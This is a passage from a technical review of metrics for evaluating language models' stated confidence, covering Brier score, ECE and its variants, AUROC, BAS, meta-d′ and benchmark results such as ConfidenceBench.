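B's confidences separate its answers perfectly, so its resolution equals the uncertainty, and all that remains of its score is the reliability term. Relabelling 95% as 100% and 60% as 0% would remove that too. A has no reliability error to remove and no resolution to work with. (If a bin mixes several confidence values, the three parts no longer add up exactly.)

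The uncertainty term makes raw Brier scores hard to compare between models with different accuracy. ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare their models with a baseline of 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and stating 25% each time. A model that is right 80% of the time can beat that baseline by always saying 80%, as A does. But a model that is right half the time can beat it only if its confidence is higher, on average, when it is right than when it is wrong.

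A fairer baseline is each respondent's own uncertainty term, which is the Brier score they would get by stating their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question. In one test of 200 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% right with a Brier score of 0.103, and a human volunteer got 70.5% right with a score of 0.105. Their baselines were 0.143 for Gemini and 0.208 for the volunteer, so Gemini's stated confidences cut its score by 28%, while the volunteer's cut theirs by about half. The two differed considerably on this measure despite their nearly equal Brier scores, though the comparison covers only one person and one test.

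### AUROC and the error rate of the answers kept

AUROC compares every correct answer with every error:

AUROC = (pairs in which the correct answer has higher confidence + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

Both models have 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. In all of B's pairs, the correct answer has the higher confidence, so B scores 1. All of A's pairs are ties, which get half credit, so A scores 0.5. How ties are counted matters a great deal for models that state few different values. A program would report 0 for A if it gave ties no credit and 1 if it gave them full credit.

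AUROC doesn't show where in the confidence ranking the errors fall. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 20 wrong. The first model ranks ten of its errors above all its correct answers and the other ten below them. The second ranks all 20 errors in the middle, with 40 correct answers on each side. Both models have an AUROC of 0.5. But if a system gives only the 30 most confident answers, a third of them will be wrong with the first model and none with the second.

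An evaluator with such a system in mind can measure this directly by sorting the answers by confidence, keeping the top k and computing their error rate. Selective accuracy is one minus that rate. If the system keeps 90 answers, B's error rate is 10/90, or 11%. A's is 20% on average however many answers the system keeps, because A's confidence gives no basis for choosing among them.

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) averages this error rate over every k from one answer to all of them. Kim and Kang put tied answers in random order and take the expected result, so the score doesn't depend on the order of the data file. AURC is 0.20 for A and 0.02 for B. Like the Brier score, it mixes discrimination with accuracy. A model that is right half the time and ranks its answers perfectly has an AURC of 0.16, which looks worse than the 0.10 of a model that is right 90% of the time and can't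 rank its answers at all.

### Which measures reward truthful confidence

A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when a forecaster states the true probability. The Brier score is one. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states s. The expected score is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = p(1 − p) + (s − p)²

Only the last term depends on s, and it is smallest when s equals p. When p is 0.8, stating 80% gives an average score of 0.16, stating 100% gives 0.20, and stating 50% gives 0.25.

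Truthful confidence statements don't always give the best expected ECE. For example, a model might be able to tell that half of its answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half a 70% chance. If it states those figures truthfully on 100 questions, its ECE will average about 0.04, from chance variation alone. If it instead states 80% every time, it no longer distinguishes the two groups, but its average ECE improves to about 0.03 because accuracy varies less in one group of 100 than in two groups of 50. The expected Brier score is better for the truthful statements, at 0.15 compared with 0.16 for the constant one.

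The difference can be far larger. In an example from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a forecaster who reports the exact probability of every event gets an ECE of at least 1/3, while one who always says 50% gets a small ECE, due only to sampling error. This can happen when every forecast is a different number and the evaluator doesn't group them, so each forecast is compared with a single outcome. According to the paper, existing repairs to ECE, including smoothed versions, also give the constant forecast a better score. The paper proposes a measure that doesn't.

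A forecaster that sees the outcomes as they come in can also cheat by using dishonest forecasts to cancel out earlier errors. Suppose it gave 50% for 100 coin tosses and 53 came up heads. It can then give 50% for six events that it knows won't happen, which brings the group to 53 out of 106 and its ECE to zero. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, found that all the existing measures they examined were far from truthful in this setting, and they proposed one under which honesty is close to optimal. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no measure can be exactly truthful in this setting and still give low errors to calibrated forecasts and high errors to miscalibrated ones.

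A language model that answers each question in a fresh conversation has no access to its record, so it can't improve it this way. The choice of score doesn't change a finished model's output either, but it does affect which models and recalibration methods developers choose. A developer who chooses by ECE alone may end up with something like A.

### How serious are the faults of ECE?

The choice of bins is the best-known problem. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes the two usual options, which are bins that cover equal ranges of confidence and bins that hold equal numbers of answers. Either way, a tiny change in confidence can move answers across a boundary. If A's stated confidence were 80.1% on its correct answers and 79.9% on its errors, a bin boundary at 80% would separate them and raise its ECE from 0 to 0.32, while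 its Brier score would hardly change. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee et al., 2024) works out exactly when such jumps occur.

Small samples bias ECE upward. Even a perfectly calibrated model won't get exactly 80% right in every sample of answers given at 80% confidence, and ECE counts each deviation as an error. If such a model gives the same confidence on all 100 questions of a test, its ECE averages about 0.03. If its confidences are spread evenly over ten bins, the average is about 0.10, and it takes about 1,000 questions to bring that down to 0.03. On a small test, a model that uses more of the confidence scale therefore tends to get a higher ECE, even if it is equally well calibrated.

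Making the bins very narrow doesn't help. With one answer per bin, ECE becomes the average distance between confidence and outcome, so a model can improve its score by overstating its confidence. By that measure, A scores 0.32, while an equally accurate model that always gives 100% confidence gets a better score of 0.20.

*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) replaces the bins with a moving average. At each point on the confidence scale, the method averages the difference between outcome and confidence over all answers, giving more weight to answers whose confidence is close to that point. It then adds up the size of these averages along the scale. More smoothing never raises the score, so the method needs a rule for how much to use. It uses the amount at which the width of the smoothing equals the score, so evaluators don't have to set anything.

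The smoothed score is 0 for A and about 0.13 for B. When A's confidences move by a tenth of a percentage point, its smoothed score rises only to about 0.02, while its binned ECE jumps to 0.32. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that the smoothed score is always between d/2 and 2√d, where d is the smallest average amount by which the confidences would have to change to become perfectly calibrated.

Evaluators who use a smoothed measure need to say which one. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists another "smooth ECE", which has a fixed width, and a "smooth calibration error". The smoothed estimate that Kim and Kang used sets the width by a different rule. A smoothed measure also still leaves out discrimination, as A's perfect score shows. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes a related problem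 with smooth ECE's plots. They revealed the faults of one recalibration method but made it hard to compare two others, because they don't show how sharp the recalibrated forecasts are.

### When confidences sit on a few values

Language models' confidence statements mostly use a handful of round numbers, which makes the binning problem much less serious. Błasiok and Nakkiran say that giving each value its own bin is reasonable when a forecaster uses only a few values, as Finnish rain forecasters did with multiples of 10%.

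The choice of bins also doesn't affect ECE if a model is overconfident at every value it uses. The gaps between confidence and accuracy then all have the same sign, so none of them cancel and ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. For very overconfident models, ECE is little more than that difference. This may be why Kim and Kang found that replacing ten-bin ECE with any of three alternatives changed which signal looked better in only one of their 20 combinations of model and question set, although one alternative changed a single result by 0.092.

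Ten equal-width bins can still hide miscalibration, because confidences of 90%, 95% and 100% all fall into the top bin. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on half of its answers, all of which are right, and 100% on the other half, of which 90% are right. Ten-bin ECE is 0, because the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 95%. With a separate bin for each confidence value, ECE is 0.10, and the bins show that the model is less accurate when it is more confident.

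Better bins can't remove the error that clustering itself causes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* proves that if an answer has probability p of being right, its expected Brier score is at least p(1 − p) plus δ² times the share of confidence statements that are δ or more away from p. For example, if an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model states 80% or more in 95% of samples, the expected score is at least 0.21 + 0.5² × 0.95 ≈ 0.45.

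### Scoring the decision to answer

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) bases its measure on what a user does with the confidence. Its Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) assigns a payoff of 1 to a correct answer, 0 to a withheld answer, and −t/(1 − t) to an error, where t is a threshold that is higher the more the user minds errors. The expected payoff of answering is at least 0 only if the chance of being right is at least t, so the system answers when the stated confidence reaches t. The table shows the average payoff per question for the two models.

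| Cost of an error | Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 80% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 99 | 99% | 0 | 0 |

When errors carry only a small penalty, both models answer every question, so B's better discrimination gives it no advantage. At a threshold of 80%, A still answers every question, and the penalties for its errors cancel out the credit for its correct answers. At a threshold of 99%, neither model answers any question, even though all the answers B gives with 95% confidence are correct.

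BAS averages the payoff over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which works out to a simple score for each answer with stated confidence s:

- s, if the answer is correct
- s + ln(1 − s), if it is wrong

A scores 0.48 and B scores 0.70. A model that never answers scores 0, so a user with no particular threshold in mind would do better to ignore a model with a negative BAS. BAS is also a proper scoring rule, because an answer with probability p of being right and stated confidence s has an expected score of s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest at s = p.

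The logarithm makes confident errors very expensive, and this can separate models that other measures treat as equal. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same ECE (0.68 and 0.69) and AURC (0.75 and 0.74), but BAS was −2.97 for Llama and −1.26 for Mistral. Llama had made more of its errors at close to 100%. (In the paper's invented example of two models with equal ECE, the figure is really the average distance from the outcome. With ten bins, the model with the disastrous error would have had the lower ECE, 0.20 against 0.30.)

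A score this sensitive depends on details that have little to do with the model. An error at 100% would score minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues treat any confidence above 99.99% as 99.99%, which makes −8.21 the lowest possible score for an answer. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses the same limit to evaluate AI agents, notes that a single near-certain error can dominate the score. With a limit of 99.9%, the lowest would be −5.91. Models often state 100%, so the choice of limit can change their scores considerably. More than half of the −8.21 comes from thresholds above 99%, where one error outweighs 99 correct answers, and few users have such preferences. Wu and colleagues allow for other weightings of the thresholds, but the ones they try give even more weight to cautious users.

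BAS adds less to older measures than one might expect from its derivation. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, also penalizes confident errors heavily, and Wu and colleagues found that the two measures were highly correlated in their data. They differ in how they treat underconfidence. If a model gets one answer right and one wrong, its log loss is 3.45 whether its stated confidence is 99.9% both times or 0.1% both times, but its BAS is −2.45 in the first case and about zero in the second. BAS therefore suits a system that can abstain, where needlessly withholding an answer does little harm, but not a reader who wants to know what "0.1%" means.

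BAS can also show how little recalibration achieves when discrimination is poor. Wu and colleagues recalibrated Llama 3.3 on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and tested it on others. Its ECE fell from 0.68 to 0.015, and its BAS rose from −2.97 to 0.024. But the model gets 19% of these questions right, and stating 19% confidence every time would give a BAS of about 0.020. The recalibrated confidences are no longer misleading, but they are hardly more useful than a constant 19%.

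### Intervals and the number of errors

Each of these scores needs a confidence interval because it comes from a limited sample of questions. The usual method is the bootstrap. The evaluator draws a new sample of the same size from the graded answers, with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two models or two signals, the evaluator should use the same resampled questions for both and compute the interval for the difference, as Kim and Kang do with 10,000 resamples.

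The width of the interval around a Brier score depends mainly on the number of questions. On 100 questions, A's score is 0.16 ± 0.05 and B's is 0.074 ± 0.03.

The number of correct answers or errors, whichever is smaller, limits how precisely AUROC can be estimated. An accurate model makes few errors, and additional correct answers only help locate those few errors more precisely in the confidence ranking. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for a true AUROC of 0.75, assuming that confidence is normally distributed with the same spread for correct answers and errors.

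| Questions | Errors | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | ±0.04 |
| 1,000 | 20 | ±0.11 |
| 10,000 | 20 | ±0.11 |

Under the same assumption, a margin of ±0.05 requires about 90 errors. A model that is right 98% of the time needs about 4,500 questions to make that many. A test of fixed size therefore measures discrimination less precisely as models improve.

Chance variation raises ECE even when a model is perfectly calibrated, and resampling adds more of it. A resampled interval that excludes zero is therefore no evidence that a model is miscalibrated. A better test is to simulate a perfectly calibrated model many times. In each simulation, the evaluator keeps the stated confidences, marks each answer correct with a probability equal to its confidence, and computes ECE. With B's confidences, the simulated ECE would average about 0.03, so B's ECE of 0.16 reflects real miscalibration.

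Asking the same questions repeatedly is no substitute for asking more questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked each of their 200 questions three times and report the variation between runs. This variation shows how much a model's replies change, but not how much the result depends on the choice of questions. If the squared errors vary about as much as A's and B's do, a Brier score from 200 questions has a margin of error of ±0.02 to ±0.03. That is too wide to rank the two leading models and the volunteer, whose scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.105.

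### Choosing a measure

| Practical question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Can a reader take "90%" at face value? | Accuracy at each stated value, with the number of answers, and ECE as a summary |
| Is the model too sure or not sure enough? | Average confidence minus accuracy |
| Which answers should a person check first? | AUROC |
| How many errors get through if the system gives only its most confident 80% of answers? | Error rate among those answers |
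| How good are the confidences as probabilities? | Brier score with its three parts, next to the score for always stating the overall accuracy |
| Is it worth answering, given what an error costs? | Average payoff at that cost, or BAS if the cost is unknown |

If the evaluator knows the threshold or the share of answers that the finished system will use, the result at that setting is more informative than an average over all settings. AUROC, AURC and BAS all give weight to settings that may never be used.

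If evaluators publish a table that lists each stated confidence with its number of correct and wrong answers, readers can compute whichever measure in this section answers their question. The table would have fewer than 30 rows for most models and one row for A.

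## Can self-monitoring be measured apart from knowledge?

A model that knows more about a subject usually has more evidence for judging its own answers. Suppose one model gets 93% of a test right with an AUROC of 0.80, and another gets 69% right with an AUROC of 0.66. The first model separates its correct answers from its errors better, but perhaps only because it had better evidence about each question. Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, argued that the measures then in use could not distinguish better self-monitoring from better knowledge, because they depended on people's task performance and on which answer people favoured. Their alternative, meta-d′, puts discrimination on the same scale as task performance, so researchers can divide the first by the second.

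### From d′ to meta-d′

The method comes from signal detection theory and needs a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. The theory assumes that each sentence gives the model some amount of evidence, a single number that tends to be higher for positive sentences. For each kind of sentence, the evidence follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The model answers "positive" when the evidence is above a threshold, called the criterion. The distance between the averages of the two distributions is d′ ("d prime"), which researchers estimate from the answers:

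d′ = z(share of positive sentences called positive) − z(share of negative sentences called positive)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A model that labels 84% of the positive sentences and 16% of the negative ones "positive" has a d′ of about 2. If the same model were biased towards "positive", it might give that label to 93% of the positive sentences and 31% of the negative ones. Its accuracy would fall from 84% to 81%, but its d′ would still be about 2.

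The theory also predicts how well the model's confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. The farther the evidence is from the criterion, the more likely the answer is to be right. An ideal observer bases its confidence on that distance without losing any information. The table shows the AUROC this observer would reach if the criterion were midway between the two distributions and confidence were finely graded.

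| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that the evaluator actually collected. The model with 93% accuracy has a d′ of 3, but an ideal observer would need a d′ of only 2 to reach its AUROC of 0.80. Its meta-d′ is therefore 2, and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.67. The model with 69% accuracy has a d′ of 1 and the highest AUROC that this allows, so its ratio is 1. AUROC favours the first model and the ratio favours the second. (In practice, software fits meta-d′ to the full distribution of ratings for correct and wrong answers, which also allows for a coarse rating scale or an off-centre criterion.)

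This ratio is the usual measure of metacognitive efficiency. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 as meaning that 30% of the evidence available for a decision is lost when the person judges that decision. According to Liu and colleagues, a ratio above 1 means that confidence draws on information beyond what drove the answer.

The ratio is a poor guide to which model to use. Someone who wants few errors and wants to catch those that occur should choose the first model in the example, despite its lower ratio. The ratio is more useful to a developer, because it suggests how much a model's confidence statements could improve even if its answers did not.

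All of this assumes that the evidence varies equally for both kinds of sentence and that difficulty is roughly constant. If the evidence varies more for one kind, confidence can look more informative for one of the two answers even though the model judges both equally well, a misreading that Maniscalco and Lau (2014) warn against in *Signal detection theory analysis of type 1 and type 2 data*. Difficulty is rarely even roughly constant in question sets for language models. Meta-d′ also doesn't show why efficiency is low. As Fleming and Lau point out, noisy evidence and unsteady thresholds for "high confidence" both reduce efficiency.

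### How independent is the ratio?

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on data from people who made two-choice judgements about what they saw. He first checked that each measure responds to worse confidence ratings by lowering confidence by one point on correct answers and raising it by one point on errors in a small share of the trials. All 17 measures fell. In one data set, changing 2% of the trials this way lowered the average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98.

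He then compared easy trials with hard ones. In a separate test, he recoded the ratings to make people look more or less confident overall. The table gives the average change in four of the measures, in standard deviations. A perfectly independent measure would score 0 in both columns.

| Measure | Easy minus hard trials | High minus low overall confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 |
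| meta-d′ / d′ | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| meta-d′ − d′ | −0.58 | 0.43 |

The ratio removes most of the effect of difficulty but overcorrects slightly, and subtraction overcorrects more. Guggenmos (2021) had reached a similar conclusion in *Measuring metacognitive performance*. Neither is fully independent of performance, but the ratio comes much closer. Rahnev found that favouring one answer over the other had no strong effect on any measure, though that test had only ten participants.

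The ratio does better on independence than on reliability. When Rahnev computed it from 100 trials at a time, odd and even trials gave similar results, with a correlation above 0.83. With 50 trials, the average correlation for the 17 measures was only 0.42. Agreement between days was poor even with 400 trials, at 0.42 for the ratio compared with 0.84 for d′. AUROC was more consistent across days, but perhaps only because it partly measures d′. Guggenmos also reported poor reliability within a single data set, which Rahnev attributes to mixing different experimental conditions.

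Rahnev still recommends the ratio as a default, preferably on tasks where d′ is above 1, because dividing by a small d′ gives erratic results. He warns against assuming that a ratio below 1 means lost information, since unsteady thresholds can lower it and a mixture of easy and hard items can raise it. Fleming and Lau's reading of a ratio of 0.7 as a 30% loss of information is therefore too literal for most real data.

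### Three models on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean applied the ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative (20,000 trials), whether it came from speech or writing (10,000 trials), and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it (10,000 trials). They saw one sentence at a time, each in a new conversation, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

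| Task | Model | d′ | meta-d′ | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
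| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine ratios were below 1 by more than the margin Servajean and Servajean had set for trivial differences. When they compared models on the same task, they mostly reached the same conclusions with AUROC as with the ratio, because the models usually had a similar d′.

AUROC and the ratio gave different results when one model was compared across tasks. GPT-5's ratio was nearly the same on positive and negative sentences as on speech and writing, but its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.73, which alone would suggest much worse self-monitoring. DeepSeek's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.57 between the first and third tasks, again with no significant change in the ratio. Across the nine results, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′. Mistral's ratio fell as well as its AUROC, from 0.90 on the first task to 0.77 and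 0.69 on the others, so its self-monitoring does seem to depend on the task.

DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower ratio (0.69 against 0.77), and both differences are statistically significant. Servajean and Servajean chose this pair to illustrate the problem, and they attribute the conflict between the measures to Mistral's lower d′. The rating scale probably contributed too, because outside the first task Mistral used essentially two of the five ratings, which produces many ties. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1.77 would have an AUROC of 0.77 with finely graded ratings, but at most 0.71 with two. Using fewer ratings can therefore lower a model's AUROC even if its d′ stays the same.

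Few evaluations of language models are large enough for this method. Even with 10,000 trials, the 95% interval for Mistral's ratio on the third task ran from 0.58 to 0.81. Interval width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a test of 400 questions would give a margin of about ±0.6, which is too wide to distinguish a poor ratio from a perfect one.

Servajean and Servajean also tested whether the models adjust their criterion to risk, by telling them that one of the two answers carried a high risk. On every task, GPT-5 became more reluctant to give the risky answer. Its criterion on speech and writing was −1.21 when one answer was risky and +1.00 when the other was. With a d′ of 2.3, it would give the risky answer to only about half of the sentences for which that answer was correct. The other two models mostly shifted in the same direction, but by less,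 and in two cases a warning had no significant effect.

This experiment also tests the theory's assumption that the criterion and d′ are separate. If they are, a warning about risk should change the criterion but not d′. In 19 of 27 comparisons, d′ did not change significantly, but in four it changed by between 13% and 41%, and three of those four involved GPT-5. Treating the two as separate is therefore a reasonable approximation for these models, with clear exceptions.

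### Separation by failure prediction

*Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar method, DMC, and applies it to multiple-choice questions. The researchers paired each correct option with each wrong one, in both orders, to make two-option questions. They then tested how well a model's confidence in its answers predicted its failures. DMC calculates the d′ that a model with ideal self-monitoring would need to predict failures that well, and divides it by the tested model's actual d′.

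Liu and colleagues call the result closely analogous to the ratio of meta-d′ to d′. Wang and colleagues represent ideal self-monitoring by requiring accuracy to rise with every step in confidence, but their signal detection model already meets this requirement whenever d′ is positive and the confidence thresholds are in order. DMC therefore computes, in effect, nearly the same ratio with a different fitting procedure.

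The table shows average results on eight question sets, with three ways of obtaining confidence.

| Model | Stated number | Several candidate answers with probabilities | Agreement among repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but the method of obtaining confidence affects the score at least as much as the model does. GPT-3.5 scores higher when its confidence is taken from repeated answers than GPT-4 does when it states a number. The ratio therefore describes a model together with a confidence method, even if it fully removes the effect of knowledge.

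Wang and colleagues' main evidence that DMC separates self-monitoring from knowledge is its stability. For GPT-3.5, the standard deviation of the DMC score across the eight question sets was less than 1% of its average, compared with 29% to 73% for AUROC. But a measure that always gave the same score would also be stable, and a good measure should vary if self-monitoring differs between subjects.

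The scores are also more stable than sampling error would suggest. With stated numbers, all eight of GPT-3.5's scores lie between 0.319 and 0.328, while Servajean and Servajean had margins of at least ±0.03 with 10,000 or more trials. The tables give no intervals, so it is hard to tell whether the stability comes from the model or from the fitting procedure. The AUROC figures used for comparison also look odd, because they vary more than eight values between 0.5 and 1 can, which is about 38% of their average. Some of GPT-3.5's AUROCs must have been below chance, unless the researchers computed them in an unusual way.

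### Why the ratio fails for open-ended questions

In a two-choice task, d′ depends only on which answer was right and which one the model gave, whereas meta-d′ also depends on the model's confidence ratings. An open-ended question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has no fixed pair of answers, so d′ can't be calculated for it.

An evaluator can still get a ratio from the software by entering "correct" and "incorrect" in place of the two kinds of sentence, and confidence levels in place of the model's responses. The software then calculates d′ from how often correct answers and errors fall in the upper half of the confidence scale, and meta-d′ from how the same answers spread over the finer levels. Both figures now measure how well confidence separates correct answers from errors. If the confidence levels of correct answers and errors follow normal distributions with equal spread, the two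 figures are equal, and the ratio is 1 whether the confidence is excellent or nearly useless.

An early version of Cacioli's study of four small open models used the ratio in this way. He has since replaced it, because the differences he found between models did not measure efficiency. They closely tracked how widely token confidence was spread among errors relative to correct answers (rank correlation 0.95). This relative spread ranges from 0.78 for Mistral to 1.18 for the base version of Llama 3 in the corrected data, but it does not measure self-monitoring.

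Servajean and Servajean accept that researchers can extend the method beyond two-choice tasks by relabeling answers as correct or incorrect, but warn that its assumptions may then fail. When the method doesn't apply, they advise caution in comparing discrimination across conditions with different performance.

### Information about correctness

Cacioli now uses normalised mutual information, from a family of measures that the neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed in 2023. It is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

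normalised information = (uncertainty before seeing the confidence − uncertainty after seeing it) / uncertainty before seeing it

Uncertainty here is entropy, measured in bits. It is 1 bit when an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and 0 when the outcome is certain. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, so the uncertainty is 0.97 bits per answer. It has high confidence in 60 answers and gets 50 of them right, and it has low confidence in the other 40 and gets 10 right. The uncertainty is 0.65 bits in the first group and 0.81 in the second, or 0.71 on average. Knowing the model's confidence therefore removes about 26% of the original uncertainty, so the normalised information is 0.26. The AUROC of this fairly useful signal is 0.79.

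The measure requires confidence values to be grouped (Cacioli used eight groups), but it doesn't need a second answer option or normal distributions. In a limited sample, even meaningless confidence appears to carry some information, so he shuffled the confidence values among the answers 2,000 times and subtracted the average result from the original one.

However, the ratio is mainly meant to adjust for how much evidence the model had, and normalised information adjusts only for how many answers are right. An ideal observer on a two-choice task would score 0.06 with a d′ of 1, 0.19 with a d′ of 2 and 0.32 with a d′ of 3, although its self-monitoring is perfect each time. In Cacioli's data, the measure ranks the four models in the same order as AUROC on both question sets, and he notes that AUROC would have supported the same conclusions.

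Each model in the study answered 8,000 questions at seven temperatures (settings that control how randomly the model chooses words), for a total of 224,000 answers. The table gives the results at a temperature of 1, with the corrected grades.

| Model | Accuracy, trivia | Normalised information, trivia (95% interval) | Normalised information, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.478 | 0.300 (0.282–0.322) | 0.145 |
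| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.584 | 0.263 (0.244–0.284) | 0.157 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.560 | 0.206 (0.189–0.226) | 0.085 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.627 | 0.151 (0.135–0.170) | 0.108 |

On trivia, Llama-3-8B-Base's token confidence carries about twice as much information as Gemma's, although Gemma gets more questions right. Greater knowledge therefore doesn't guarantee more informative confidence. But the ranking changes on the second set, questions that people typed into a search engine. Cacioli describes Gemma's confidence as the least informative on both sets, but in his figures Mistral's ranks last on the second.

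The results at different temperatures are better evidence that accuracy and informativeness can change separately, because they compare each model with itself. As the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1, accuracy fell for all four models. Normalised information varied by less than 0.03 for three of them, and by 0.10 for Llama-3-8B-Base, whose confidence became more informative as its accuracy fell.

Cacioli also kept only the half of each model's trivia answers with the highest token confidence. Accuracy rose by 26 points for Llama-3-8B-Base, 24 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 17 for Gemma, and the gains of all four models ranked in the same order as their normalised information. With four models, this would happen by chance one time in 24. The comparison also favours less accurate models, which have more room to improve. A perfect confidence ranking would have raised accuracy by 48 points for Llama-3-8B-Base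 and 42 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Llama-3-8B-Instruct achieved a slightly larger share of its possible gain (59% against 55%), which reverses the order of these two models.

Evaluators have no tested equivalent of the ratio for open-ended questions. They could offer two possible answers to each question, as Wang and colleagues did, but choosing between two answers is a different task from producing one. Fleming and Lau mention that researchers studying people can instead adjust the difficulty until everyone performs equally well, and then compare AUROCs. With language models, this would mean giving the stronger model harder questions, so the models would no longer be taking the same test.

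## What do overall scores show about current models?

Published evaluations mostly give every model the same test, so a better score can mean better confidence or simply more knowledge.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues built ConfidenceBench to test stated confidence in 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private, to keep them out of training data. A quarter of the questions describe physical scenes, such as a marble in a mug with a hole in it that someone turns upside down. Another quarter require exact calculations, and another ask for a particular word in a well-known text. The researchers intended the rest to be unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The prompt asks for a probability from 0 to 100 and explains that 25 means a random guess.

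The table shows nine of the models. The right-hand column gives the Brier score that each would get by always stating its overall accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 |
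| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The last five did worse than the benchmark's random-guessing baseline of 0.1875. Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored better than they would have by stating their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, so their confidence adds some information. Gemini 2.5 Pro only matched that constant-confidence score, because its miscalibration cancels out whatever information its confidence provides. Sonnet 4 would have done slightly better with constant confidence, and Flash-Lite far better. Flash-Lite mostly states either about 25% or more than 80%, and its accuracy hardly rises with its confidence.

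Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie for the top score for different reasons. Opus's confidence lowers its score by about 44% compared with the constant. Gemini's lowers its score by only 28%, but Gemini matches Opus overall because it answers more questions correctly.

More reasoning may improve a model's confidence statements even when its accuracy barely changes. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort, while its accuracy stayed between 75% and 77%. But a difference of 0.02 is close to the sampling error on 200 questions.

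Two features of the test affect how to read these scores. The better models stated about 25% confidence on the unknowable questions but got far more than a quarter right. The answer options must have contained clues, so these questions don't cleanly test whether a model recognises that it can't know something. The researchers also scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, because dropping refusals would favour models that refuse hard questions. But most refusals on the word questions were about copyright. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, so a good part of its score depends on this rule rather than its stated confidence.

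### MMLU-Pro and questions with images

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested ten models on 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The ten include newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, though both already have successors. Each model gave an answer, a justification of at most 30 words and a probability from 1 to 100.

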